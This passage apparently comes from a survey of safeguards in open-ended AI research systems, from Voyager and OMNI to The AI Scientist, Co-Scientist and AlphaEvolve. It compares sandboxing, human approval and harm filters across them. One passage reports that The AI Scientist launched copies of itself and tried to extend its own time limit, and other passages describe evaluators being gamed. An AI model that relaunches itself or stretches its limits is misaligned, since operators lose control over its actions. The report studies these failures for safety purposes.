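Voyager appeared in May 2023 and OMNI in June, when Clune's 2019 essay and the 2020 proposals by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman were already available. OMNI-EPIC followed in May 2024, three months after Tang and colleagues recommended restricting tools and using critic models to check for harm. Clune co-wrote both OMNI papers and Lehman co-wrote the first, so both teams knew the early proposals first-hand.

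### Voyager's harmless game

Wang and colleagues discuss safety in a two-sentence impact statement. They call Minecraft "a safe and harmless 3D video game environment" and add that anyone who applied Voyager to physical robots would need to take extra care and build in safety constraints, which they don't specify.

The worst that can happen to the character in Voyager is death, which has little consequence because the software revives the character nearby with its inventory intact. The critic receives the character's health but is instructed to judge whether the task succeeded. A program that finds a diamond and nearly kills the character would therefore count as a full success. A robot's developer would have to limit the robot's movement and also make damage count as failure, which the published cycle doesn't do.

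Voyager's impact statement covers the game but not the computer that runs the agent's JavaScript. Wang and colleagues mention no sandbox for that code in the paper or its appendices, so the entry for Voyager is "not mentioned". They cite CLAIRify, the chemistry system, and describe its rule-based verifier, which sends errors back to the language model. Voyager instead gets its error messages from running the program.

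### Eight rules for the next task

The closest thing Voyager has to a policy on what the agent may attempt is the prompt it uses to get each new task from GPT-4. The prompt contains eight numbered rules.

| Rule in the curriculum prompt | Bearing on harm |
|---|---|
| 1. Act as a mentor and suit the task to the player's progress | None |
| 2. Name the exact resources to collect, items to craft or creatures to kill | Makes tasks easier for a person to review |
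| 3. Propose one short task, such as "Mine", "Craft", "Kill" or "Cook" with a quantity and an object | Also easier to review, though killing is a standard task |
| 4. Don't make the task too hard | Keeps the agent from some things it would do badly |
| 5. Make the task novel and interesting, and look for rare resources and better equipment | Pushes the agent towards the unfamiliar |
| 6. Repeat tasks only when necessary | None |
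| 7. Don't ask for a shelter, even at night | Rules out a precaution |
| 8. Avoid tasks that need more than the player's status to verify, including all placing, building, planting and trading | Rules out some changes to the world and allows others |

Wang and colleagues explain that the constraints make the proposed task "achievable and verifiable". They don't mention harm, and two of the rules would be odd choices for preventing it. Rule 7, for example, forbids shelters, which are one of the most basic precautions against the monsters that come out at night in Minecraft. The reason given in the prompt is that the player wants to explore rather than stay in one place.

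Rule 8 excludes building and planting tasks but allows mining and killing, because the critic works from text. It can count mined ore in the inventory or treat rotten flesh as proof that a zombie was killed, but it can't check whether a hole has the right shape. A rule meant to limit damage to the game world would probably exclude mining and killing instead.

These rules are also only instructions in a prompt, which GPT-4 can fail to follow. Wang and colleagues report that, despite rule 4, the curriculum sometimes included tasks requiring a "copper sword" or "copper chestplate", neither of which exists in the game. If the same prompt included a rule against harmful tasks, GPT-4 could break that rule too.

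GPT-4 would not always have had the information to follow such a rule either. Wang and colleagues add details to the prompt gradually, so that the agent starts with basic skills. The prompt lists nearby creatures only after the agent has completed five tasks, and the character's health only after fifteen. Until then, GPT-4 chooses the next task without knowing whether the character is close to death.

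### Programs that people can read

Wang and colleagues call Voyager's skills interpretable because each skill is a program that a reviewer can read. The prompt for writing code tells GPT-4 not to write infinite loops or register event listeners, which are pieces of code that stay active and respond to later events. Yet one skill in the appendix, catchFiveFishSafely, has two loops with no limit of their own, which a programmer could notice in a minute or two. One keeps exploring until it finds water. The other tries again whenever the game cancels the fishing, and doesn't count the cancelled attempt. If the character never found water, the program would keep searching until something else stopped it.

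Anyone reviewing Voyager's skill library would have to read the code itself. Voyager also stores a short description of each skill, but it prompts GPT-3.5 to describe only the main function and leave out any helper functions. Wang and colleagues say that people can read the skills, which is true, but they don't report that anyone checked the library for problems.

### From a human critic to a camera

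The Voyager paper uses human feedback only in its building demonstration, where people took the place of the critic and the curriculum. The critic's verdict, given after a program has run, determines whether the program enters the skill library. The person acting as critic therefore had prior approval over what the agent kept, but not over its actions. Those acting as the curriculum had prior approval over the tasks.

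A later system, *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), did the same work without the human critic. It replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and gave screenshots from the character's viewpoint to the curriculum, the code writer and the critic. Smyth and Suglia also replaced Voyager's rules against shelters and building with encouragement to build and an instruction to carry at least 16 blocks of dirt as scaffolding. This supports the plain reading of rule 8, that it made up for a critic that couldn't see, because they dropped the rule once their critic could.

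VoyagerVision adds no new safeguard and has no safety or impact statement. Since its agent stays inside Minecraft, the advice about robots doesn't apply to it. One new line in the code-writing prompt tells GPT-4o to give the exact reason if it can't help with a request. This could make a refusal easier to spot in the logs, but Smyth and Suglia don't explain the line and may have added it for debugging.

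People checked the critic's judgments in one experiment. Smyth and Suglia switched off the curriculum and gave the agent five structures to build, with ten attempts at each. The critic reported 20 successes in the 50 attempts, and people confirmed 18 of them. Both wrongly approved attempts were pyramids, and the critic had approved four pyramids in total.

These errors all occurred on one of the more complicated structures, where human review would have been most useful, and in an ordinary run each would have put a faulty program into the skill library. One wrong approval in ten may still be tolerable in a game. Smyth and Suglia used human review only to measure the system, and they describe no manual check for their 12 open-ended runs. VoyagerVision is only one descendant of Voyager, and other developers may have been more careful.

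### How OMNI chooses what to practise

OMNI trains its agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, receives rewards and adjusts its neural network. A large world offers endless tasks that the agent could learn but nobody would care about, such as small variations on a task it already knows. To choose which tasks to train on, Zhang and colleagues combine two judgements.

1. The system measures *learning progress*, the change in the agent's success rate on each task over training. A task the agent has mastered shows no change, and neither does one it always fails, so both receive little weight.
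2. A language model considers what the agent can already do and judges which of the other tasks would be interesting and which boring.
3. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and leaves the interesting ones alone.
4. It draws tasks at random in proportion to the final weights, trains the agent on them and repeats the process as the success rates change.

If $L_i$ is the weight that task $i$ gets from learning progress, and $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one, the chance of drawing task $i$ is

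$$p_i=\frac{L_i\,m_i}{\sum_j L_j\,m_j}.$$

Here is an invented example, with a kitchen robot that has just learned to heat a mug in the microwave.

| Task | Learning progress | Judgement | Final weight | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat a second mug | 0.30 | Boring | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| Crack an egg | 0.10 | Interesting | 0.10 | 99.7% |
| Open the fridge (mastered) | 0 | Boring | 0 | 0% |
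| Cook a three-course meal (always fails) | 0 | Interesting | 0 | 0% |

The robot would spend three quarters of its time on mugs if it used only learning progress, and about half its time on failed attempts to cook dinner if it used only the language model's judgement.

Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a proviso about AI safety. They also give a more practical warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. Earlier researchers tried to define interestingness with a formula, and their algorithms found ways to score well without doing anything interesting. A language model's judgement is harder to exploit, but an agent that trains against it for long enough may still find its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues propose human feedback as a remedy but leave it to future work.

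OMNI resembles the preference model that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed in 2020. A language model trained on human writing can replace a preference model without anyone having to compare results by hand. But OMNI uses its language model to judge what is interesting.

### OMNI-EPIC writes the world as well

In OMNI the tasks come from a narrow range of environments. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, remove much of this limit by having language models write new environments as Python code. The archive starts with a few task descriptions, and the system then repeats this cycle:

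1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including failed ones. A language model reads them and proposes a new task that should be learnable and interesting. This is the filter before generation, and it works by instructing the model that makes the proposal.
2. A language model turns the description into code. If the task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, one function puts the robot at the start of the bridge, another moves the segments, a third rewards progress and a fourth ends the attempt when the robot falls off.
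3. If the code doesn't compile, the error messages go back to the model for another try. After five failed repairs, the system discards the code and asks for a different task.
4. A model compares the new task and its code with the most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. This is the filter after generation. If the answer is no, the system drops the task.
5. A robot learns the task by reinforcement learning in PyBullet, a physics simulator.
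6. An automatic success detector judges the result. Successful tasks join the archive, and so do tasks that the robot still fails after a set number of revisions, with a label saying so.

The filter after generation is needed because the model in step 1 sees only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this process to a researcher having an idea after reading a few papers and then checking the literature to see whether it is new.

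This cycle never pauses for human input. The language model also writes the reward for every task, whereas Voyager used no rewards and relied on the critic's verdict on whether a task had succeeded. Faldor and colleagues mention two tasks that could share the same simulated world, kicking a ball into a moving target and steering the ball around it. Only the reward determines which of the two the robot learns, so a mistake in that function could train it to do the opposite of the description. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, a machine now sets the explicit incentives, and a trained agent may develop incentives of its own. Their 2020 scheme therefore fits OMNI-EPIC better than it fits Voyager.

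Faldor and colleagues write in their introduction that general-purpose agents promise great benefits, "provided we can address the critical safety and existential risks involved", and they cite Clune's essay and the 2020 paper on the risks specific to open-ended algorithms. This acknowledges the problem but does not count as adopting a safeguard.

The experiments by Faldor and colleagues have two limits that would help a cautious developer, though neither is there for safety. The robot can only stand still, move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, and jump. They chose this simple robot to save computation. The generated code is for one simulator, PyBullet, which they call a first step towards a system that could write any code, including code that installs or modifies other simulators. Writing for PyBullet does not sandbox the code, because a Python program that uses PyBullet can also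 open files and connect to the internet unless something outside the program prevents it. A version that installed software would need network access and permission to change files, which a sandbox would normally restrict first.

Like Wang and colleagues, Faldor and colleagues mention interpretability as a reason for storing things as code, and they keep a plain description of the task beside the code. A reviewer could compare the two to catch a reward that doesn't match its description, but would never finish because the archive has no size limit.

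### Interesting and unsafe

All three systems favour tasks that are new and worthwhile. Voyager uses one rule in a prompt, OMNI uses a weight, and OMNI-EPIC uses two separate judgements. These methods would keep out harmful tasks only to the extent that those tasks also look boring.

Zhang and colleagues ran part of their work in a simulated kitchen, and their examples of random tasks include putting a knife in the microwave. A language model might well reject that task as pointless, but suppose the robot in the invented kitchen is asked to sterilise the knife there. The task is new and has a sensible purpose, and because the robot can already use the microwave, it makes quick progress, say 0.30. In a real kitchen, the knife could also throw sparks and start a fire. If the language model judges the task interesting, the weights become 0.30 for the knife, 0.10 for the egg and 0.0003 for the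 second mug, so the robot spends 75 per cent of its attempts on the most dangerous task in the list.

A good language model might still reject the knife, because it was trained on many warnings about metal in microwaves and may not rate a fire hazard as worthwhile. This is the best argument for counting the filter as a partial safeguard, and it probably holds for crude cases. But the criteria in OMNI's kitchen prompt concern novelty and worth, and those that Faldor and colleagues list for their second filter are novelty, surprise, diversity and worth. The model would have to take the fire risk into account while answering a question about something else. A robot that has done only ordinary things has also not yet tried dangerous ones, so the novelty criterion favours the hazard.

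The filter also acts at the wrong time. Once the robot has mastered the knife, its learning progress falls to zero and further knives become boring, so the filter would discourage it from repeating the dangerous task after it had learned how. Checking that the microwave is empty before switching it on is worth doing every time, but it becomes boring after the first.

OMNI's penalty is also too mild for this purpose. In the earlier example with 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks, the boring ones still get about 0.6 per cent of the attempts. That hardly matters when the aim is to save training time, but it would matter if those tasks could cause harm, such as starting fires.

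Filtering for harm requires asking separately whether a task is dangerous. In OMNI, the system could multiply each weight by a factor $s_i$, equal to 0 if a model or a person judges the task dangerous and 1 otherwise. This would remove the knife task and return the egg task to 99.7 per cent. In OMNI-EPIC, the check on the code would have to come before step 3. Some Python errors appear only when part of the program runs, and the code may already have done something by the time of the second interestingness filter.

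Answering the question also requires knowing whether the robot is in a simulator. A simulated knife harms nobody, and if the simulator includes sparks, an agent can safely learn there that the idea is a bad one. Developers whose agents never leave a simulation therefore have a decent reason not to forbid dangerous tasks. That reason doesn't apply to the code that creates the simulation, because it runs on a real computer. A program could delete a folder while building an obstacle course, and judging the course to be new and worthwhile would not prevent that.

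## What the papers on automated scientists report

The agents in the game and task papers worked mostly in simulation. Automated scientists run experiments on ordinary computers or propose them to laboratories, and other people may read and act on the results. The AI Scientist appeared in August 2024, after Ecoffet, Tang, Hughes and their colleagues had published their recommendations. Clune was again a co-author. Two chemistry agents from 2023, ChemCrow and Coscientist, are a useful comparison because they already had access to equipment that handles real chemicals.

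### How The AI Scientist picks and judges ideas

The AI Scientist scores its own ideas for changing a small piece of machine-learning code. Lu and colleagues let it search Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, to check whether the ideas are new. Aider, a coding assistant, carries out the ideas that pass, with up to five rounds of experiments for each. A language model reviews the finished papers using the guidelines of a large machine-learning conference.

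The team tried four language models on three research topics. The table shows how many ideas remained after each step, totaled across all three topics.

| Language model | Ideas | Passed the novelty check | Finished the experiments | Became a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 |
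| Total | 616 | 515 | 317 | 290 |

The novelty check removed 101 ideas, about one in six, and failed experiments removed almost twice as many. Each model judged its own ideas, and on one topic GPT-4o approved all 51. Lu and colleagues observe that models tend to overrate their ideas. The model that proposed the idea they study most closely rated it 9 for interestingness, but the automated reviewer gave the finished paper an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection.

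Like OMNI's filter, this check does not assess whether an idea could do harm. The failed experiments limited what the system produced, but only by accident, and better models will fail less often.

The automated reviewer's form has a field for ethical concerns, which the model filled in with "false" for the sample paper. The review takes place after the experiments have run, and the decision to accept depends on the overall score.

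Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to a 2022 conference. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 65 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for people in a separate experiment. But it accepted 31 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, against 17 per cent for people. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, uses a newer reviewer that misses fewer good papers but accepts more bad ones. It accepted 52 per cent of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected.

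If the newer reviewer received 100 weak papers and 10 good ones, it would accept 52 of the weak papers and about 8 of the good ones, so roughly six in seven accepted papers would be weak. This makes it a poor filter for an archive that later research builds on.

In the 2024 runs, the reviewer did not influence later ideas. Lu and colleagues had described a cycle in which reviews go back into the archive, but to save time they generated the ideas without waiting for reviews.

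People checked the work only afterwards, when Lu and colleagues read a selection of the papers and compared the main numbers in one of them with its experiment logs. The numbers matched, but the text named the wrong graphics processors and described a slightly worse result as a "3.3% improvement". They advise readers to check the code by hand before trusting any result, and they published the papers, run files and logs so that others could do so. This later inspection is useful, but it also exposes a weakness of readable output in this family of systems. The paper is the system's own account of its work, so someone who reads only the paper may be misled.

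Two of the four models, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B, have openly available weights. The team could therefore have analysed their internal workings, but the main text reports no such analysis.

### A sandbox for users to add

Lu and colleagues state that their code has "minimal direct sandboxing". In some runs, the program launched copies of itself or tried to extend its own time limit. They recommend that users run it in a container, block internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limit storage. These safeguards are not built into the system, so anyone who skipped the paper's section on limitations would have run the code with very little isolation.

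They also mention benefits of having few guardrails. For example, they had forgotten to create a results folder, and the system noticed and fixed the error. This is a weak argument against a sandbox, because a container with a writable working folder would have allowed the same fix.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the time-limit incident as happening in a "controlled sandbox" with fixed time limits. This is compatible with the 2024 account if "sandbox" means little more than a separate workspace, or if the team isolated the system in some way that isn't in the released code. The 2024 account deserves more weight, because the developers wrote it soon after the runs and had no reason to make their system look less safe than it was.

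*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system that no longer needs starting code. It writes an experiment from scratch, runs it immediately, and then repairs it or develops it further, exploring several variations at once as branches of a tree. The settings allow 21 experiments in the first stage and 12 in each of the next three, so one research idea can lead to 57 programs. Each program may run for up to an hour, and the whole process for up to 15 hours. Nobody has to read a program before it runs, and the main text does not mention a sandbox.

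The second version also needs more internet access than the first, which could not download datasets. The second version has instructions to fetch them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, so the 2024 advice to block everything except Semantic Scholar would stop it from getting its data. A later research agent, described in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), can download data and still run its experiments in isolation. It allows network access while it installs software and downloads data, then cuts the connection before the experiment starts. Each experiment gets its own container, which the system deletes afterwards. The developers built this from standard tools, so a similar arrangement would have been feasible in 2025.

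### The workshop submissions

Yamada and colleagues tested whether a paper written by their system could pass human peer review at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative and unexpected results. The organisers and the conference leadership agreed to the experiment, and the University of British Columbia's ethics board for behavioural research approved it.

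The organisers told reviewers beforehand that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and let them decline to review such papers. According to one sentence in the 2025 paper, reviewers learned of the experiment only after the review. That sentence presumably refers to the details of the experiment, since the paper describes the advance notice twice.

Yamada and colleagues describe the three submitted papers as fully autonomous. Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text, so the description is fair for any single run. But people made several choices around those runs:

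1. They gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about 20 ideas.
2. They changed the prompt to ask for more practical subjects, such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more.
3. They picked three ideas from the 40 or so, based on how well each fitted the theme and how interesting it might be.
4. They ran each idea several times and chose the best complete paper for each, judging its coherence and scientific quality.

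The paper compares the researchers' role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. This report classes that as prior approval at two points, because a person had to agree before an idea received a full run and before a paper left the laboratory. The code did not require prior approval. The researchers judged work on its quality, and the paper doesn't describe anyone rejecting an idea because it was dangerous. There may have been no dangerous ideas to reject, since these were machine-learning ideas about pest detection and arithmetic.

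The three papers went into review with 40 others. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions. The organisers would probably have accepted it. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance, because researchers had not yet settled whether and how such work should enter the scientific record. Yamada and colleagues also believe AI-generated papers should always be labelled, and say they label their own.

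The successful paper tested a way to help a neural network combine familiar elements into new expressions, and reported that it did not work. When the team inspected the code, they found an overlap of about 57 per cent between the training and test data, which could make the results unreliable. The reviewers mainly criticised the reasoning behind the method and the narrow range of experiments. Peer review was a weaker after-the-fact check than the team's own inspection because the reviewers judged the paper, while the problem was in the code.

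The ethics approval is the closest any system discussed so far has come to one of Tang and colleagues' recommendations, that a committee approve researchers' plans before an agent carries them out. But this board dealt with an experiment on people, and its conditions protected the reviewers. The withdrawal protected the scientific literature, and neither measure would have stopped a faulty program from filling a disk.

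### What the journal version changed

The version in *Nature*, published in March 2026, treats the two AI Scientists as one system with two modes, only one of which starts from human-written code. It is more open than the 2025 paper about the human role in the workshop experiment. The 2025 paper calls the researchers' choices "high-level" management, while in the later version Lu and colleagues write that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". They add that the same papers would have appeared without this filtering, along with many others and at a higher cost. That is probably true, but the workshop would then have received the other papers too, unless somebody held them back.

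The 2025 paper lists interest, coherence and scientific quality as its selection criteria, while the *Nature* article lists fit with the workshop's theme, code that correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, and proper formatting. Checking the code is a better safeguard than judging how a paper reads, but it tests for correctness, not harm. The withdrawal rule also broadened, from any accepted paper in 2025 to every AI-generated submission in 2026, whatever the outcome.

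The journal version covers containment less fully than the first paper. It gives time limits for experiments, two hours in one mode and one hour in the other, but omits the 2024 admission about minimal sandboxing and the advice to use a container. It names "unethical or dangerous experiments" among the concerns and calls for more research on keeping open-ended AI safe, citing a 2020 paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman. That paper recommended the same research six years earlier and shares an author with the journal version.

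### Scientists choose what reaches the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, works mainly on biomedical questions, and people do the laboratory work. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates to pick the winners. Another agent refines the top-ranked hypotheses.

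By default, each Co-Scientist hypothesis must fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe, so a highly novel hypothesis can still fail. The safety criterion is that outputs "will be controlled to prevent enabling unsafe, unethical, or harmful research". The filters in OMNI and The AI Scientist have no separate safety criterion.

The criterion sets a goal without specifying how the system enforces it. Gottweis and colleagues refer readers to a supplementary note for more on safety. The critic and the tournament are both quality checks, since the paper describes the critic's job as checking correctness, quality and novelty, and the tournament rewards whichever hypothesis wins the debate. The criterion's wording may have been written after the system's launch in February 2025, because the current text mentions models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

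One of the system's successes shows how hard it is to apply a safety criterion. Researchers asked it how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance, spread among different species of bacteria. It proposed that these pieces use the tails of various viruses to reach new hosts, which matched an unpublished laboratory finding. Doctors need this knowledge to fight resistance, but it also concerns how harmful genes spread. A filter that blocked the topic would have blocked useful research, so a safety check here has to judge what an answer would enable someone to do.

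Human review was stronger. Scientists could correct the system's goal at any time, comment on its hypotheses or add their own, and they decided which proposals to test. In a study of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked drug candidates. Five were tested in the laboratory, and three of them slowed the growth of cancer cells. In a second round, the system searched for candidates without human feedback, but experts again chose which three to test. One had a marked effect.

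This is prior approval at the point where an idea becomes a physical experiment. It was also practical, because 30 proposals are few enough to read. The experts chose mainly on scientific grounds, such as whether a drug acts on several processes involved in the disease. Their knowledge would probably also let them notice an obviously dangerous proposal, but Gottweis and colleagues don't list danger among the main grounds for selection.

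The team also restricted the first leukaemia search to 2,300 approved drugs, because approved drugs can reach patients sooner. These drugs already have known safety profiles, and the restriction is a simple case of the constrained exploration that Sheth and colleagues recommended. It was easy to define here because regulators had already drawn up the list.

Gottweis and colleagues expect that Co-Scientist could one day connect to automated laboratories and run the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment by itself. That would remove the expert's choice of which hypotheses to test, which is the best-documented safeguard in the system.

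*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a research system in which users can switch human review on or off. A person always supplies the research idea, so the system is less open-ended than The AI Scientist. Its agents then review the literature, run experiments and write a report. In autonomous mode, each phase begins as soon as the previous one ends. In co-pilot mode, a person reads the work after each phase and either lets the agents continue or sends them back with notes.

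In co-pilot mode, the person sees the experiments only after the code has run, but decides what the next phase may build on. The person could therefore catch a false result before it reached the report, but could not stop a program from deleting files. The examples of feedback concern quality, such as a missing paper or technique. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on Agent Laboratory, used autonomous mode for its own experiments and mentions co-pilot mode as a way to improve the research. Because co-pilot mode is optional, users who want many results quickly may leave it off.

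### Agents that can make chemicals

ChemCrow and Coscientist answer users' requests and don't set their own research agenda, so they are not open-ended in the sense used here. But they show which safeguards their developers thought necessary when a language model could act on the physical world.

*ChemCrow* (2023) describes a language model with 18 tools, including literature search and programs that work with molecules and reactions. The model can also send tasks to a robotic platform that synthesises chemicals. Its developers wanted to help expert chemists and make chemistry more accessible to non-experts. Google's team could rely on oncologists to question a strange proposal, but a non-expert using ChemCrow may not recognise one, so the built-in checks matter more.

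ChemCrow's tool for screening hazardous requests is a full safety check because it screens for harm, regardless of whether the chemistry is interesting. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) describes the safety tools as an addition meant to reduce misuse. It also mentions that users receive information from PubChem, a public database of chemicals, for their own protection. The ChemCrow paper includes safety controls among its 14 use cases. Such a demonstration shows that a check can work, but not how often it fails or how easily a user could evade it by rewording a request.

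*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023) introduced Coscientist, a different system from Google's similarly named one. The paper withheld the code, data and prompts because of safety concerns and promised to release them in later versions. Two authors carried out initial computational safety studies. One author oversaw the agent's experiments, though "oversaw" could mean that he approved each step or that he watched and could intervene.

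Withholding the code is a safeguard that no other paper here reports. It makes misuse harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which protections the system contains. The AI Scientist released everything, so anyone could run the system and confirm how little isolation it had.

### Do safeguards grow with the hazard?

ChemCrow, Coscientist and Google's Co-Scientist can all lead to physical experiments, and the paper on each reports some measure aimed at dangerous research, whether a screening tool, safety studies or a safety criterion. The AI Scientist works only on computers, and the main text of the paper on each of its two versions describes no comparable check on the system's ideas.

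This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only five systems. Even if hazard made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the three systems with such measures were exactly the three with a route to a laboratory, since there are ten ways to pick three systems out of five. The two AI Scientists also come from largely the same team, so they are hardly independent.

Other differences could also explain the pattern. Users give the chemistry agents their tasks, so there is a request to screen. Chemists also have databases of dangerous substances, while nobody has a comparable list of dangerous machine-learning experiments. Both chemistry papers had been public for more than a year when The AI Scientist appeared, so its developers had examples to follow, and timing does not explain the pattern.

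The other safeguards did not consistently match the danger an agent posed. The AI Scientist could damage the computer it ran on, and a container would have reduced that danger with little effort, but its developers left users to set one up. The AI Scientist-v2 had the most formal approval process, with an ethics board and consent from conference organisers, although it posed no physical danger. Its workshop experiment involved human reviewers, and universities already had rules for research on people. Existing rules and the papers each team cited explain its choice of safeguards at least as well as physical hazard does.

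The hazard a system poses can also change after publication. In 2024 Lu and colleagues warned that a version of their system with access to a laboratory run by robots could create dangerous viruses or poisons before anyone could intervene. Their 2026 article mentions automated chemistry laboratories as a possible next step, and the code for both versions of the system is public. Anyone who connected that code to such a laboratory would already have a novelty search and an automated reviewer, but would have to add a check for dangerous substances.

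In the table below, "not mentioned" refers to the main text of the paper, and a dash marks a point left open.

| System | Prior approval | Later inspection | Sandbox | Check for harm | Quality or novelty check | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | None, the cycle is automatic | Authors read selected papers, code and logs | Minimal, with a stricter one recommended to users | An ethics field in the automated review, after the experiments | Self-assigned scores, literature search, automated reviewer | Readable papers, code and logs |
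| The AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | For ideas and submissions, not for running code | Authors reviewed papers and code, and workshop reviewers read the papers | Not mentioned, apart from time limits | Not mentioned | Literature search, selection by language models | Readable papers, code and plans |
| Google's Co-Scientist (2025) | Experts chose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory | Experts rated hypotheses | – | Safety is a default criterion | Automated critic and tournament | Readable hypotheses with citations |
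| Agent Laboratory (2025) | Optional, before each new phase | Optional, after each phase | – | – | Language models score code and reports | Readable reports |
| ChemCrow (2023) | – | – | – | Tools that screen for hazardous chemicals | – | – |
| Coscientist (2023) | An author oversaw experiments, at an unspecified stage | – | – | Initial safety studies, with code and prompts held back | – | – |

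## What the papers on evolutionary code search and self-modifying agents report

The AI Scientist used a language model to review its finished papers, which could misdescribe the experiments behind them. Evaluation in evolutionary code search is more reliable because the evaluator runs each candidate program and measures the result. But developers have also applied the technique to agents' own code, where every change the system keeps alters the agent that makes later changes.

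### Select, rewrite, run, score, store

Systems of this kind repeatedly select a program from the archive, rewrite it with a language model, run and score the new version, and store it if it meets a set standard. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* likens AlphaEvolve's loop to natural selection. The language model supplies the mutations, and the evaluator, which the user typically provides, measures fitness.

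*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) apply the loop to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code, so it can rewrite its own program.

| Step | AlphaEvolve | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Some of the better programs | The best agent so far | Any stored agent, with better odds for high scores and few offspring |
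| Rewrite | A language model proposes changes | The agent edits its own code | The agent reads its test logs, picks a new feature and edits its own code |
| Run | The evaluator runs the program | The new agent attempts coding problems | The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code |
| Score | The user's scoring function | Accuracy, cost and time | Share of tasks solved |
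| Store | Top-ranked correct programs | Each agent with its results | Every agent that compiles and can still edit code |

Isolating the evaluator addresses most of the danger in AlphaEvolve. But a self-modifying agent can run shell commands while it rewrites its code, so its developers have to isolate the rewriting as well as the testing.

The selection rule affects how long a bad change can last. Suppose, as a simplification, that the Darwin Gödel Machine picks agents in proportion to their score divided by one plus their number of offspring. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.30 and has none gets 0.30. Between these two, the system picks the weaker agent three times out of four, whereas the Self-Improving Coding Agent would always pick the stronger one. Picking weaker agents helps the search because they may contain useful ideas,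 but it also allows an agent with an unnoticed fault to become a parent many rounds later. A reviewer who deletes that agent must also find its descendants.

### Readable programs in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's results have had the most direct effect on working equipment. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve had been in production for over a year. The rule helps Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres, and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*.

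The scheduling rule must have been in use by about May 2024, a month before Hughes and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published their recommendations. Its developers could have consulted Clune's essay, the 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues, and the list by Tang and colleagues, but nothing later.

In the announcement, Google DeepMind lists interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment as operational advantages of human-readable code. Interpretability here means that people can read the output. VentureBeat likewise reports that engineers can easily interpret, debug and deploy the code. Neither source describes an actual review. Someone at Google probably did read a rule that schedules work across its data centres, and if an engineer had to agree before it was deployed, that would count as prior approval. But readable code is evidence only that a review was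 possible, not that it happened or that anyone looked for particular dangers.

The announcement also presents readability as a benefit on top of strong performance. It gives no reason to think Google would accept a slower rule because people could understand it, and that choice would better show how much the company values readability.

Google still emphasized readable results when it began selling AlphaEvolve. Beyer (2026) announced in July that all Google Cloud customers could use the system, which returns "human-readable, optimized code". Customers supply a starting algorithm and their goals, so they must decide for themselves whether to read the result before using it in a chip or a logistics network.

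### People write the evaluator

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data. In its setup, a programmer writes the instructions, supplies a first version of the code and provides the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then generates, compiles and scores new versions, and returns only top-ranked correct programs to its database. Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve calls this an "autonomous pipeline" of language models.

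According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards led to valid solutions. For example, suppose someone asks for the best way to pack circles into a square but forgets to forbid overlaps. The system piles the circles on top of one another, the evaluator gives the result an excellent score, and the person adds the missing rule before the next run.

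This is later inspection, and it affects the next search because the person changes what that search will reward. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested in 2020 that people change the incentives of a search as it runs. Correcting the evaluator also takes far less reading than approving every program, since the correction applies to all later candidates. However, the experts wanted valid mathematics, where an invalid answer mostly wastes time. If an engineer learned about a missing constraint from a fault in a data centre, the consequences would be more serious.

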